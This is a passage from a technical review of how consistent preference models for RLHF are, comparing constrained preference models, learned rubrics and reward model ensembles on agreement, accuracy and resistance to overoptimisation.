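| 10,000 | 0.99 | 95% | 0.03 |

Real CPMs will differ from these numbers. The penalty on large weights reduces the noise, and positively correlated features strengthen the signal, so both should raise agreement. Responses to the same prompt often resemble each other, which makes each comparison less informative and lowers agreement. Most of the improvement should still come in the first thousand comparisons. No such simple calculation exists for a fine-tuned network with 3 billion weights, whose behaviour also depends on its pretraining and on the details of its training run.

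### Two models with 10,000 comparisons each

Go and colleagues tested agreement on two datasets about helpfulness. HH-RLHF contains the conversations Bai and colleagues collected, and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) contains replies people wrote to online posts. They took 20,000 single-turn comparisons from each dataset and trained two models per method, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000. The standard preference model was Flan-T5-XL with a scalar output, and one of the CPMs used the same pretrained network as its extractor.

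A smaller model, Flan-T5-Large, wrote 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. Model A chose the best of n responses, and the researchers compared the average scores that A and B gave to A's choices. They tested n up to 256 for the standard model and the Flan-T5 CPM, but only up to 16 for the GPT-3.5 version because of the computation required. Scoring all 25,600 responses on 13 features takes 332,800 prompts.

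The two CPMs' scores stayed much closer together than those of the two standard models, even at n = 256. The result was the same when model B made the selection. Go and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fitted weights, which limits how much a model can fit the quirks of a particular sample. They also expect the pattern to continue beyond n = 256 because the curves are smooth. For the GPT-3.5 version, that would mean extrapolating a long way from n = 16.

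The standard models differed in both their training samples and their random seeds, while the CPMs effectively differed only in their samples. A logistic regression with a fixed penalty has, in practice, a single best solution, so training a CPM twice on the same data gives the same model. Two standard models with different seeds can differ even when trained on identical comparisons. Go and colleagues did not train two standard models on the same 10,000 comparisons, so their results don't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of seeds. A developer will care about the total gap either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because more comparisons reduce sampling error but may do little about differences due to seeds.

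### From 100 to 10,000 comparisons

Go and colleagues repeated the test on HH-RLHF with smaller training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons per model to see how agreement depends on the amount of data. The CPMs quickly became consistent as the data grew, and they describe the CPMs' agreement as stable above 500 comparisons. The standard models agreed poorly, especially when trained on little data.

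The threshold of 500 is approximate because it comes from only four dataset sizes, and the change could come anywhere between 100 and 1,000. The result fits the rough calculation above, in which the correlation between two models rises from 0.45 to 0.89 over that range. A threshold near 500 would help projects with small budgets, since 500 comparisons are about 1% of the first batch that Bai and colleagues collected.

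This is the most direct evidence available on how consistency changes with the number of comparisons. But Go and colleagues published the agreement results only as curves, without a table of the gaps. Each condition also has only one pair of models, so it is unclear whether standard models trained on 500 comparisons typically disagree that much or one of them happened to train badly.

### Were the chosen responses better?

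Consistent scores are of little use if the preference model picks bad responses, so Go and colleagues had each model choose the best of 16 Flan-T5 responses. They then compared its choice with a response drawn at random from the same 16. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, judged each pair in both orders to cancel out its bias towards the first response. No people took part in this evaluation. The table shows how often the chosen response won, with standard errors in brackets.

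| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 as extractor | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| CPM with Flan-T5 as extractor | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| Standard model based on Flan-T5 | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because both models use the same pretrained network and the same data. On HH-RLHF the CPM leads by 15 points, more than three times the combined standard error of about 4.5 points. On SHP it leads by less than 2 points with a combined standard error of nearly 6, which is no evidence of a difference. The GPT-3.5 version did best on both datasets, but it used a far more capable extractor, and its figures come from one round of selection instead of ten. The ten rounds drew new responses without repeating the training, so the standard errors don't include differences between training runs.

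Go and colleagues chose Claude as the judge so that no model would evaluate responses selected with its own feature scores. But their prompt asks Claude to rate each response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the CPM has a feature for each of these. Some of the CPM's lead may therefore come from sharing the judge's criteria. Human evaluators without such a checklist might have favoured it less.

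Rewording the features had little effect on the win rate. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased all the feature descriptions, the Flan-T5 version won 71.7% of its comparisons on HH-RLHF, down from 74.2% with the original wording, a difference within the margin of error.

### Did the standard model get a fair chance?

The standard models could agree poorly on small training sets partly because of how Go and colleagues trained them. They used batches of 32 comparisons and 100 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) rises to its full value. With 10,000 comparisons, the warm-up takes about a third of one pass through the data. With 1,000 comparisons it takes about 3 passes, with 500 more than 6, and with 100 about 32.

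Training also stops early if results on an evaluation set fail to improve over three checks, so a standard model with 100 comparisons may have stopped while its learning rate was still low. Its scores would then depend heavily on the random initial weights of the scoring layer. Rescaling such scores to a variance of 1 magnifies tiny, arbitrary differences, so two such models would appear to disagree strongly. If training instead continued to the end of the warm-up, it went through every comparison about 32 times, and the model may have memorised them. Neither model resembles what a careful developer would build from 100 comparisons.

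Go and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each dataset, but they don't say whether they repeated the search for the smaller training sets. The CPM has an advantage here, because cross-validation on the training data can select a stronger penalty when data is scarce. A standard model with a retuned learning rate, a shorter warm-up or fewer trainable weights might have agreed much better. Go and colleagues suggest that even their full dataset may have been too small for the standard model, which could explain why it had a lower win rate than a single prompted helpfulness score.

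The measure of agreement could also favour the CPMs. None of the 13 prompted features can exceed 10, so a CPM's score has a ceiling, apart from the contribution of length, while a standard model's score does not. As n grows, a standard model can therefore pick responses that it scores extremely high and its twin does not, while two CPMs' scores have less room to diverge. Those extreme scores are a real danger when a developer optimises a system against the model. But a small gap in scores doesn't guarantee that two CPMs pick the same response, especially if several candidates score near the top. Go and colleagues don't report how often A and B chose the same response or ordered a pair the same way.

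These objections don't disprove the result. The warm-up problem has little effect on the agreement test with 10,000 comparisons per model, where the CPMs also agreed better on both datasets. The objections mainly weaken the results for 100 and 500 comparisons, which matter most to the case for restricting the model.

### Evidence since 2023

These experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the even older Flan-T5, and newer models could change the comparison in either direction. Go and colleagues found that win rates rose steadily as the extractor grew from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, so a current extractor should produce more useful features. A current base model should also improve the standard preference model, as the previous section explained. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the curve from 100 to 10,000 comparisons.

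The closest thing to a replication is in *Dataset Featurization* (2025), which studies automatic ways to find features in text. Its researchers had GPT-4 rate responses on the original 14 features and on sets of 5, 14 and 50 features found by a language model. For each set, they trained two preference models on separate subsets of equal size and measured the gap between the models' scores under best-of-n selection. The automatically found features gave smaller gaps than the original 14 on SHP and similar gaps on HH-RLHF. The agreement test therefore works with another extractor and other features, but the experiment did not include a standard preference model as a baseline or vary the number of comparisons.

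On SHP, the 5-feature model had the smallest gap but was also the least accurate, at 61.9% against 65.9% for the original features and 67.9% for the set of 50. A more consistent model is therefore not necessarily more accurate. On HH-RLHF, the original 14 features reached 68.9%, close to the 68.4% that Bai and colleagues' formula predicts for a 52-billion-parameter standard model with 10,000 comparisons. The two figures come from different experiments and may not use the same test data, but using 14 features doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much at this scale.

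Two more recent preregistered experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues also support a short list. In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 chose between films. A language model proposed ten named dimensions for each domain, such as "privacy" for the dilemmas and "emotional depth" for the films. The researchers located each dimension as a direction among the 4,096 numbers that represent an option inside an embedding model. A preference model restricted to these directions predicted held-out choices better than an unrestricted model did, and better than one restricted to random directions. Letting participants correct the model's stated conclusions about their tastes improved the predictions further.

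These experiments tested accuracy, not agreement between independently trained models, and neither used responses from an AI system. Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 named dimensions from a collection of such responses, but these captured only about 6% of the variation between responses. The best possible set of 15 directions, named or not, would have captured about seven times as much. The ten dimensions for dilemmas and for films captured roughly 14% to 17%. Much of the missing variation may be irrelevant to what people prefer. If some of it matters, a model restricted to the named features can't learn it from any number of comparisons, and a second model with the same features will miss it too. Go and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness of their own method, that somebody has to choose the features and write the prompts before training begins.

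## The case for learning the features or criteria from the data

Several research groups have a language model read examples and then propose the features or write a rubric, so that no one has to choose the features by hand. They claim that 70 to a few thousand examples are enough, because people judge responses by a few recurring standards, such as accuracy, clarity and obedience to instructions. Once a model has found these standards, further comparisons mostly repeat them.

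Discovering features from the data can make models less consistent, though. Two CPMs with the same hand-written features differ only in their weights, but two models that each discover their own features from a small sample can differ in the features too. Discovery doesn't reduce consistency if separate samples lead to the same criteria, or if different criteria lead to the same choices.

### Features found without preference labels

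The method in *Dataset Featurization* is based on the idea that a good description of a text makes its words easier to predict. For example, a language model should predict a response better when given the descriptions "gives medical advice" and "uses a numbered list". Perplexity is the usual measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words.

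The researchers applied the method to HH-RLHF and SHP in four steps:

1. They drew 1,000 responses from each dataset. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compared each response with five others and proposed five features that set it apart.
2. They grouped the roughly 5,000 proposals into 1,000 clusters by meaning and kept one from each cluster, which removed most duplicates.
3. GPT-4o decided which responses had which features, and the researchers dropped any feature present in fewer than 5% of responses.
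4. They put the names of a response's features in front of it and measured its perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the feature that lowered the average perplexity most, then looked for the best one to add to it, and so on up to 50.

People had preferred all 1,000 responses, but the procedure doesn't use the rejected ones, so it can't learn how the two kinds differ. Comparisons are used only afterwards, to fit the weights of a CPM. The table shows the results alongside those for the 14 hand-written features. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's selected response over a random alternative.

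| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

When both lists have 14 features, the discovered list is 3.4 points less accurate on HH-RLHF and equally accurate on SHP. With 50 features, the discovered list is nearly as accurate on HH-RLHF and more accurate on SHP. It may be less accurate on HH-RLHF partly because features that help predict a text's words often describe its topic. Two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic, so such features can't help choose between them.

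The win rates don't rise with the accuracies. On SHP, the most accurate set of features has the lowest win rate. The researchers don't report the spread of either figure, so it's hard to say whether 50 features are better than 14.

### From 70 comparisons to a rubric

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use the labels from the start. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, changes no model's weights. An open language model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B, does the work:

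1. **Propose.** The model reads a prompt and two responses, knows which one people preferred, and writes criteria that would explain the choice.
2. **Verify.** It judges the same pair by these criteria. If it picks the wrong response, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times.
3. **Select.** An algorithm keeps a compact set of criteria that overlap as little as possible.
4. **Stop.** The process takes ten comparisons at a time and ends when two batches in a row add almost nothing to the set.
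5. **Organise.** The model arranges the surviving criteria under five headings, each with concrete checks.

Verifying criteria against the labels shows only that the criteria can explain the labels, and a capable language model can explain nearly any label. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, the criteria reproduced the label for 86.1% of pairs at first and for 95.8% after repeated revision. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, the model must have found criteria that reproduced at least 58% of the wrong ones.

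The selection step uses a quantity called the coding rate. Each criterion becomes an embedding, and a set R of criteria with embedding matrix E scores

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|)),

where |R| is the number of criteria and ε is 0.5. Roughly speaking, the determinant grows when the embeddings point in different directions. In an invented example with embeddings of length 1, the scores are as follows.

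| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 1.10 |
| Three unrelated criteria | 1.27 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 1.07 |

The third unrelated criterion raises the score by 0.17, while the copy lowers it slightly because it increases |R| in the denominator. On HelpSteer3, the gain became negative at the sixth batch, and the process ended after the seventh. By then it had used 70 comparisons, about 1.5% of the data, and collected about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that the remaining 98.5% would mostly have repeated the same principles.

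That conclusion is stronger than the stopping rule supports. With embeddings of length 1 and ε at 0.5, the published formula cannot exceed 2, and 60 unrelated criteria would score 1.94. Later criteria could therefore add very little to the score even if they were entirely new. The rule also measures only whether the criteria differ in meaning, not whether the judge's accuracy has stopped improving, so a rare criterion that decides many close calls adds no more to the score than an equally distinct but useless one.

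### How much the judge already knew

The best-known result in the paper comes from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge usually picks the best of four responses. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the rubric. Skywork-Reward-V2, a standard preference model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data.

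But Qwen3-8B also scored 74.4% with no rubric. Averaged over four benchmarks, it scored 81.8% without the rubric and 84.6% with it, while the Skywork model scored 82.0%. The 70 comparisons added less than 3 points to a judge that was already level with the trained model. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but the judge reasoned at length before answering, voted up to ten times per question, and used criteria from a model four times its size. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gained much less on RewardBench 2, where the rubric raised its score only from 43.8% to 45.4%. The strongest trained model in the comparison, a Llama-based Skywork model, averaged 90.9%, more than any judge with a learned rubric.

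It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the comparisons. The rubric's five headings are factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context, and the hand-written CPM list has similar criteria for all five. Qwen3-32B might have written much the same rubric without reading any comparisons, but the benchmark tables don't include a rubric produced that way. They include a hand-written judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a test for chatbots. With the largest judge, Qwen3-235B, that prompt averaged 88.5%, against 89.3% for the learned rubric.

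Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, come closer to separating the two contributions. They fine-tune Qwen3-8B to write a new rubric for each pair of responses. To make the training data, they have Qwen3-235B analyse the strengths and faults of both responses, quote the passages that support its analysis, and condense the differences into a few rules. They keep a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the preference label.

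An unmodified Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.6% over three benchmarks when the rubric writer was trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% when it was trained on 12,000. When Liu and colleagues trained the judge as well, its accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and then stayed flat up to 20,000. Having Qwen3-235B write the training rubrics in one step, without the analysis, reduced the average from 85.8% to 79.0%. That 6.8-point drop is about 17 times the 0.4-point gain from using twelve times as much data. These results support the claim that a rubric writer needs few examples, but they also suggest that much of what the writer learns comes from Qwen3-235B. The smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so these results don't show how well the method works with 100 or 500 comparisons.

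Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, improve the judge's instructions without changing the judge itself. Their system, OpenRS, has a general guideline for writing rubrics. For each pair of responses, the judge lists the differences, writes weighted criteria based on them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The weighted average of these scores gives the verdict. For example, if the first response leads by 1 on a criterion with weight 3 and trails by 2 on a criterion with weight 1, the average is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25, a slight preference for the first.

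With Qwen3-8B as the judge, OpenRS averaged 82.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork model trained from the same weights on 26 million comparisons. The average hides a split:

| Benchmark | OpenRS with Qwen3-8B | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench (factual and logical correctness) | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
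| PPE Preference, Chinese part (varied user preferences) | 73.5 | 76.4 |

OpenRS wins by a wide margin where one answer is demonstrably better and loses by about 3 points on the most subjective test. Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they scaled up forum data. The last row is probably the most relevant to a project meant to learn its own users' tastes.

OpenRS also depends on a good deal of work outside the judge. An expert wrote the initial guideline, and Jia and colleagues trained a second model to propose edits. Qwen3-235B tested each edited version on about 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, so a round of 32 versions required about 64,000 judgements. The table lists what each method needs besides the judge's training.

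| Method | Human preference data | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| *Dataset Featurization* | 1,000 preferred responses, plus comparisons to fit the weights | GPT-4o proposes the features, Llama 3.1 8B selects them, GPT-4 scores responses |
| Xie and colleagues | 70 comparisons | Qwen3-32B writes and checks the criteria |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,000 pairs for the rubric writer, 3,000 more if the judge is trained | Qwen3-235B writes the training rubrics and model judgements |
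| Jia and colleagues | About 2,000 comparisons, plus some from specialised domains | An expert's guideline, a trained editing model, Qwen3-235B as tester, experts who approve domain rules |

A small project can download most of these models, so it can still use what they have already learned. But because the results depend on that earlier learning, 70 comparisons are not enough to learn human preferences from scratch. They may be enough to get a capable model to apply standards it has already learned. Much more data could be needed where the users' preferences differ from those standards.

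### Does a second sample give the same criteria?

None of these papers reports how many criteria two independent runs share. In *Dataset Featurization*, the researchers found the features only once per dataset, so the agreement test compared CPMs that used the same features. The test therefore doesn't show whether another 1,000 responses would have produced the same list. The researchers warn that the search could settle on a merely adequate set and suggest checking the set across several runs.

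The best evidence that different criteria can work equally well comes from Xie and colleagues, who ran the whole discovery procedure five times on different samples from HelpSteer3. Each run produced a different rubric, yet the benchmark scores hardly changed. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy averaged 82.15% on RewardBench 2 (standard deviation 0.35 points) and 88.05% on RM-Bench (0.22 points). Across two judges and four benchmarks, the largest standard deviation was 0.38 points.

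Even so, two judges that are each right on 88.05% of pairs could agree on as few as 76.1%. The small spread in accuracy doesn't show that runs agree on individual pairs either, because their differences cancel out in an average. If two runs disagree on a share d of N pairs, and the disagreements fall at random, the standard deviation of their accuracy is about √(d/2N). With 10% disagreement on 10,000 pairs, that is 0.22 percentage points, the same as the figure for RM-Bench.

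Smaller benchmarks are more informative. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so 10% disagreement should produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Xie and colleagues report 0.31, or roughly one pair. Taken at face value, this means that the five rubrics led to almost identical verdicts, though such small variation is surprising for a judge that samples its answers at random. Counting disagreements directly would be better evidence. Only 140 comparisons are needed to produce two rubrics, which the same judge can then apply to a few hundred new pairs.

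Even if the verdicts match, the shared judges may be the cause. All five runs used the same model to write the criteria and the same judges to apply them. Eisenstein and colleagues' objection to split-half tests applies here too.

### When different criteria change the verdict

Some results in the same paper show that the choice of criteria can matter. When Xie and colleagues replaced their selection algorithm with a random choice of criteria, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 82.3% to 79.1%, a drop of nine times the standard deviation across their five runs.

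A larger gap appears when the rubrics come from different datasets. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-14B scored 87.7% without a rubric, 88.7% with one learned from UltraFeedback, and 83.2% with one learned from HelpSteer3. The two rubrics must therefore have led to different verdicts on at least 5.6% of the pairs, and the HelpSteer3 rubric made the judge worse. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled HelpSteer3, so the datasets differ in much more than which comparisons were sampled. This gap also looks like an exception, since most judges scored about the same with either rubric.

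Methods that write a new rubric for every pair have more chances to go wrong. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had language models write five rubrics for each of a set of difficult pairs from RM-Bench, and had GPT-5 grade the rubrics. They selected 300 pairs for which the same model had written at least one good rubric and one bad one. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right on 74.7% of these pairs with the good rubrics, 49.3% with the bad ones and about 61% with none. Replacing a good rubric with a bad one from the same model therefore changed at least a quarter of the verdicts.

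This is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose pairs with rubrics of very unequal quality. GPT-5 also graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so part of the gap follows from the grading method. Randomly drawn rubrics made little difference on average. A fixed list of 60 criteria should be less fragile than a single rubric, because the other 59 can outweigh a bad criterion.

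Kawabata and Sugawara deal with the problem by training the judge to recognise bad rubrics. For each of 5,000 comparisons, they sample 16 rubrics and keep the one that moves the judge furthest towards the human label and the one that moves it furthest away. The rubric writer learns to produce the helpful kind, and the judge learns to ignore the misleading kind. When 90% of the rubrics were bad, their Qwen3-8B judge was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary trained judge. Across three training seeds, their judge's accuracy on the benchmarks had standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.3 points. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report the spread across repeated runs for their main results.

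Writing a separate rubric for each pair can also make preferences circular. If a model gives each response one score, and A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. But OpenRS may judge A against B on accuracy and B against C on tone, so even in a single run it could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

How a project runs the judge can matter more than the rubric. Three of the papers tested Qwen3-8B on the same two benchmarks, with these results.

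| Source | RewardBench, without → with rubrics | RM-Bench, without → with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 92.9 → 93.5 | 86.9 → 88.3 |
| Kawabata and Sugawara (who also trained the judge) | 89.1 → 91.8 | 80.1 → 87.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 79.7 → 90.4 | 74.7 → 86.1 |

The score without rubrics varies by 13 points on RewardBench, and the judge in the first row does better without a rubric than the judge in the last row does with one. Differences in prompts, voting and the amount of reasoning allowed probably explain most of this variation. Jia and colleagues found a similar gap when they re-evaluated Auto-Rubric with rubrics from UltraFeedback and a version of Qwen3-235B as the judge. Auto-Rubric scored 74.3% on JudgeBench in their set-up, which graded each response separately, and 86.3% in the original paper. Two teams could therefore adopt the same written criteria and still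 get preference models that disagree.

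## The case for measuring disagreement and using it

Some researchers keep the flexible preference model, train several copies and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If five models give a response very different scores, the comparisons don't determine how good it is, and a system optimised against any one of those scores may be exploiting a mistake. Researchers can then trust those scores less or ask people about the response next. A set of models whose scores are combined into one is called an ensemble.

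Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, so this approach depends heavily on what differs between the members.

### Five pretrained networks, each fine-tuned five times

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 preference models per size. One task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Another was to judge how helpful replies were, for which they used about 22,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected.

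The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so there was little reason to choose one over another by accuracy. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Their choices differed far more. The table shows how often two of the largest models kept the same response in best-of-n selection.

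| n | Summaries, same pretrained network | Summaries, different networks | Helpfulness, same network | Helpfulness, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 61.8% | 74.6% | 66.6% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |
| 32 | 49.7% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

With 16 candidates to choose from, two models from different networks chose different ones more than half the time on both tasks. Random choices would agree only 6% of the time, so the models had learned something in common.

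Many of these disagreements involved choices between good candidates. When one of the largest models chose the best of 16 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.45, compared with 0.67 for a summary drawn at random. Models from other networks gave the same choices an average of 2.02. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained under the other models' scores, and the rest was specific to the model that made the selection.

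Using larger models did not make the networks agree more. Between the smallest and largest size, accuracy on summaries rose from 65.8% to 71.4%, but the share of best-of-16 choices that were identical across networks fell from 44.7% to 40.0%. This is some evidence against the view that a stronger base model makes preference models converge, although the largest model had only 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

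Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning on the summary task. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the system and measured the Spearman correlation between different preference models' rankings of them. The correlation fell as training went on, so the models agreed less on the optimised summaries that a developer most relies on them to judge. The drop was largest when the penalty on KL divergence was weak, and the correlation was lower between models from different networks.

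### Why a shared base model hides uncertainty

The models in most ensembles start from the same pretrained network. Suppose a model's error on a response has two independent parts, one inherited from pretraining and one that arises in fine-tuning, each with a standard deviation of 1. The typical total error is then √2, or about 1.4. But the models share the inherited part, so the spread of their scores has a standard deviation of only 1 and understates their error.

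The summary results fit this description. Models from the same network as the selecting model gave its best-of-16 choices an average score of 2.26. Their scores differed from the selecting model's own by 0.19 on average, while those of models from other networks differed by 0.43. A developer who compared only models from the same network would have found less than half of this larger gap at the largest size and less than a third at the two smaller sizes.

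In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) conjecture that a preference model can learn from few comparisons only by staying close to its pretrained network, and that models that stay close to the same network can't differ much from one another. If so, disagreement between models that share a pretrained network understates uncertainty most in the projects with the least data.

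Small projects have a further problem if every member trains on the same 1,000 comparisons, because they all see the same wrong labels and unrepresentative prompts. Changing the seeds doesn't show how the scores would have changed with a different 1,000. To address this, Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so that each trained on a different half of the data. This improved their uncertainty estimates slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also leaves each member with half the data, which is a serious loss when there are only 1,000 comparisons.

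### Ways to combine the scores

In an invented example, five preference models score two responses, U and V. They give U scores of 2.0, 1.8, −1.0, 2.2 and 2.0, and V scores of 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Four models score U about one point higher than V, and the other scores it two points lower.

| Rule | U | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.00 | U |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.00 | U |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.94 | V |
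| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.90 | V |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.67 | 1.00 | V |

The right choice depends on whether the dissenting model's low score reflects a real flaw in U or an error. Taking the median treats the score as an error and ignores it, while taking the minimum treats it as a real flaw, so a low score from any one model is enough to reject a response.

Optimisation often creates the opposite pattern, in which one model scores a response far too high. If four models give a response 0.5 and the fifth gives it 4.5, its mean is 1.3, which beats V. The median is 0.5, so using the median rejects the response. Subtracting the standard deviation (1.6) from the mean also rejects it.

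In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the existing variance rule, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. They found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection. In the example, V wins only if λ is above about 0.28. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, which moves that threshold to 0.14. A value of λ that worked in one project is therefore a poor guide for another unless the scores are on the same scale. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

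### What ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five preference models and used them for best-of-n selection. They then used a larger preference model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the original system. These are the win rates for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Preference model | Summaries, n = 64 | Helpfulness, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
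| Same pretrained network, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretrained network, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different networks, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different networks, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different networks, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different networks, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the average single model, and using different pretrained networks helped more than using different fine-tuning seeds. The plain mean did best on both tasks, although the cautious rules came out slightly ahead with smaller models on the summary task. The mean averages out errors that the members don't share, but it makes no use of their disagreement. These results are therefore good evidence for training several models, but much weaker evidence for penalising the responses on which they differ.

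The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it might have made the same mistakes. When PaLM 2, a separate language model, judged the responses, single models were again significantly worse on both tasks. Ensembles of different networks kept their advantage on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble on helpfulness.

The benefit was larger under heavy optimisation with small models. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 in reinforcement learning on the helpfulness task with the 220-million-parameter models. With a single preference model, the average score the larger model gave the resulting systems fell from 1.43 to −0.35. It fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five models from one network, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 with the mean of five models from different networks. Using different networks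 delayed overoptimisation considerably but did not prevent it.

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and trained five proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Combining the proxies' scores by taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

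In reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score from an ensemble or penalising the variance between its scores prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

The type of label noise may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Randomly reversed labels follow no pattern, so models with different seeds can fit them in different ways. Human labels contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which all the models can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human data, which is closer to what a developer would face, so their more cautious conclusion should carry more weight.

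Coste and colleagues also varied the number of training comparisons, keeping the 44-million-parameter proxies and the 25% label noise. The gains from ensembles added to the gains from more data, so a project can use both. But this experiment measured the final gold score, so unlike the curve from Go and colleagues, it doesn't show how quickly the models' disagreement shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

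### Ten scores for the same response

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) and *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan report how much ten reward models differ on the same responses. The training details match down to the number of steps and the hours of computing time, so the ensemble is evidently the same in both papers, and their results count as one piece of evidence.

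The ten models share almost all their weights, although both papers call them independently trained. Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned a single network, Gemma-2B-it, on a mixture of public preference datasets. They report that the mixture has about 50,000 comparisons, although one pass of 4,125 steps with 32 comparisons each would imply about 132,000. They then froze the network and trained ten scoring layers, or heads, on top of it. Each head multiplies the network's 2,048 output numbers by its own weights and adds up the results.

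The table shows the average variance across the ten heads on the four parts of RewardBench, first for the score of the preferred response and then for its lead over the rejected response. The last column divides the second variance by the first.

| Test | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 56% |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 28% |
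| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 2% |

The variance of the lead is the better measure because differences in level cancel out. If a head's errors on the two responses were independent, the lead would vary about twice as much as a single score. On the chat test it varied only about half as much, and on the reasoning test about 2% as much. Most of the variance in the raw scores therefore comes from harmless differences in level.

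Even the variance of the lead doesn't show how often the heads order a pair differently, because that also depends on the average lead. On the chat test, the median variance of the lead was 1.38, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.17. If the heads' leads are normally distributed with that standard deviation, about one head in 200 reverses the order when the average lead is 3, and about a third do when it is 0.5. The tiny variance on the reasoning test could mean that the heads are all confident, or that the shared network represents two similar solutions almost identically, so every head gives a lead close to zero.

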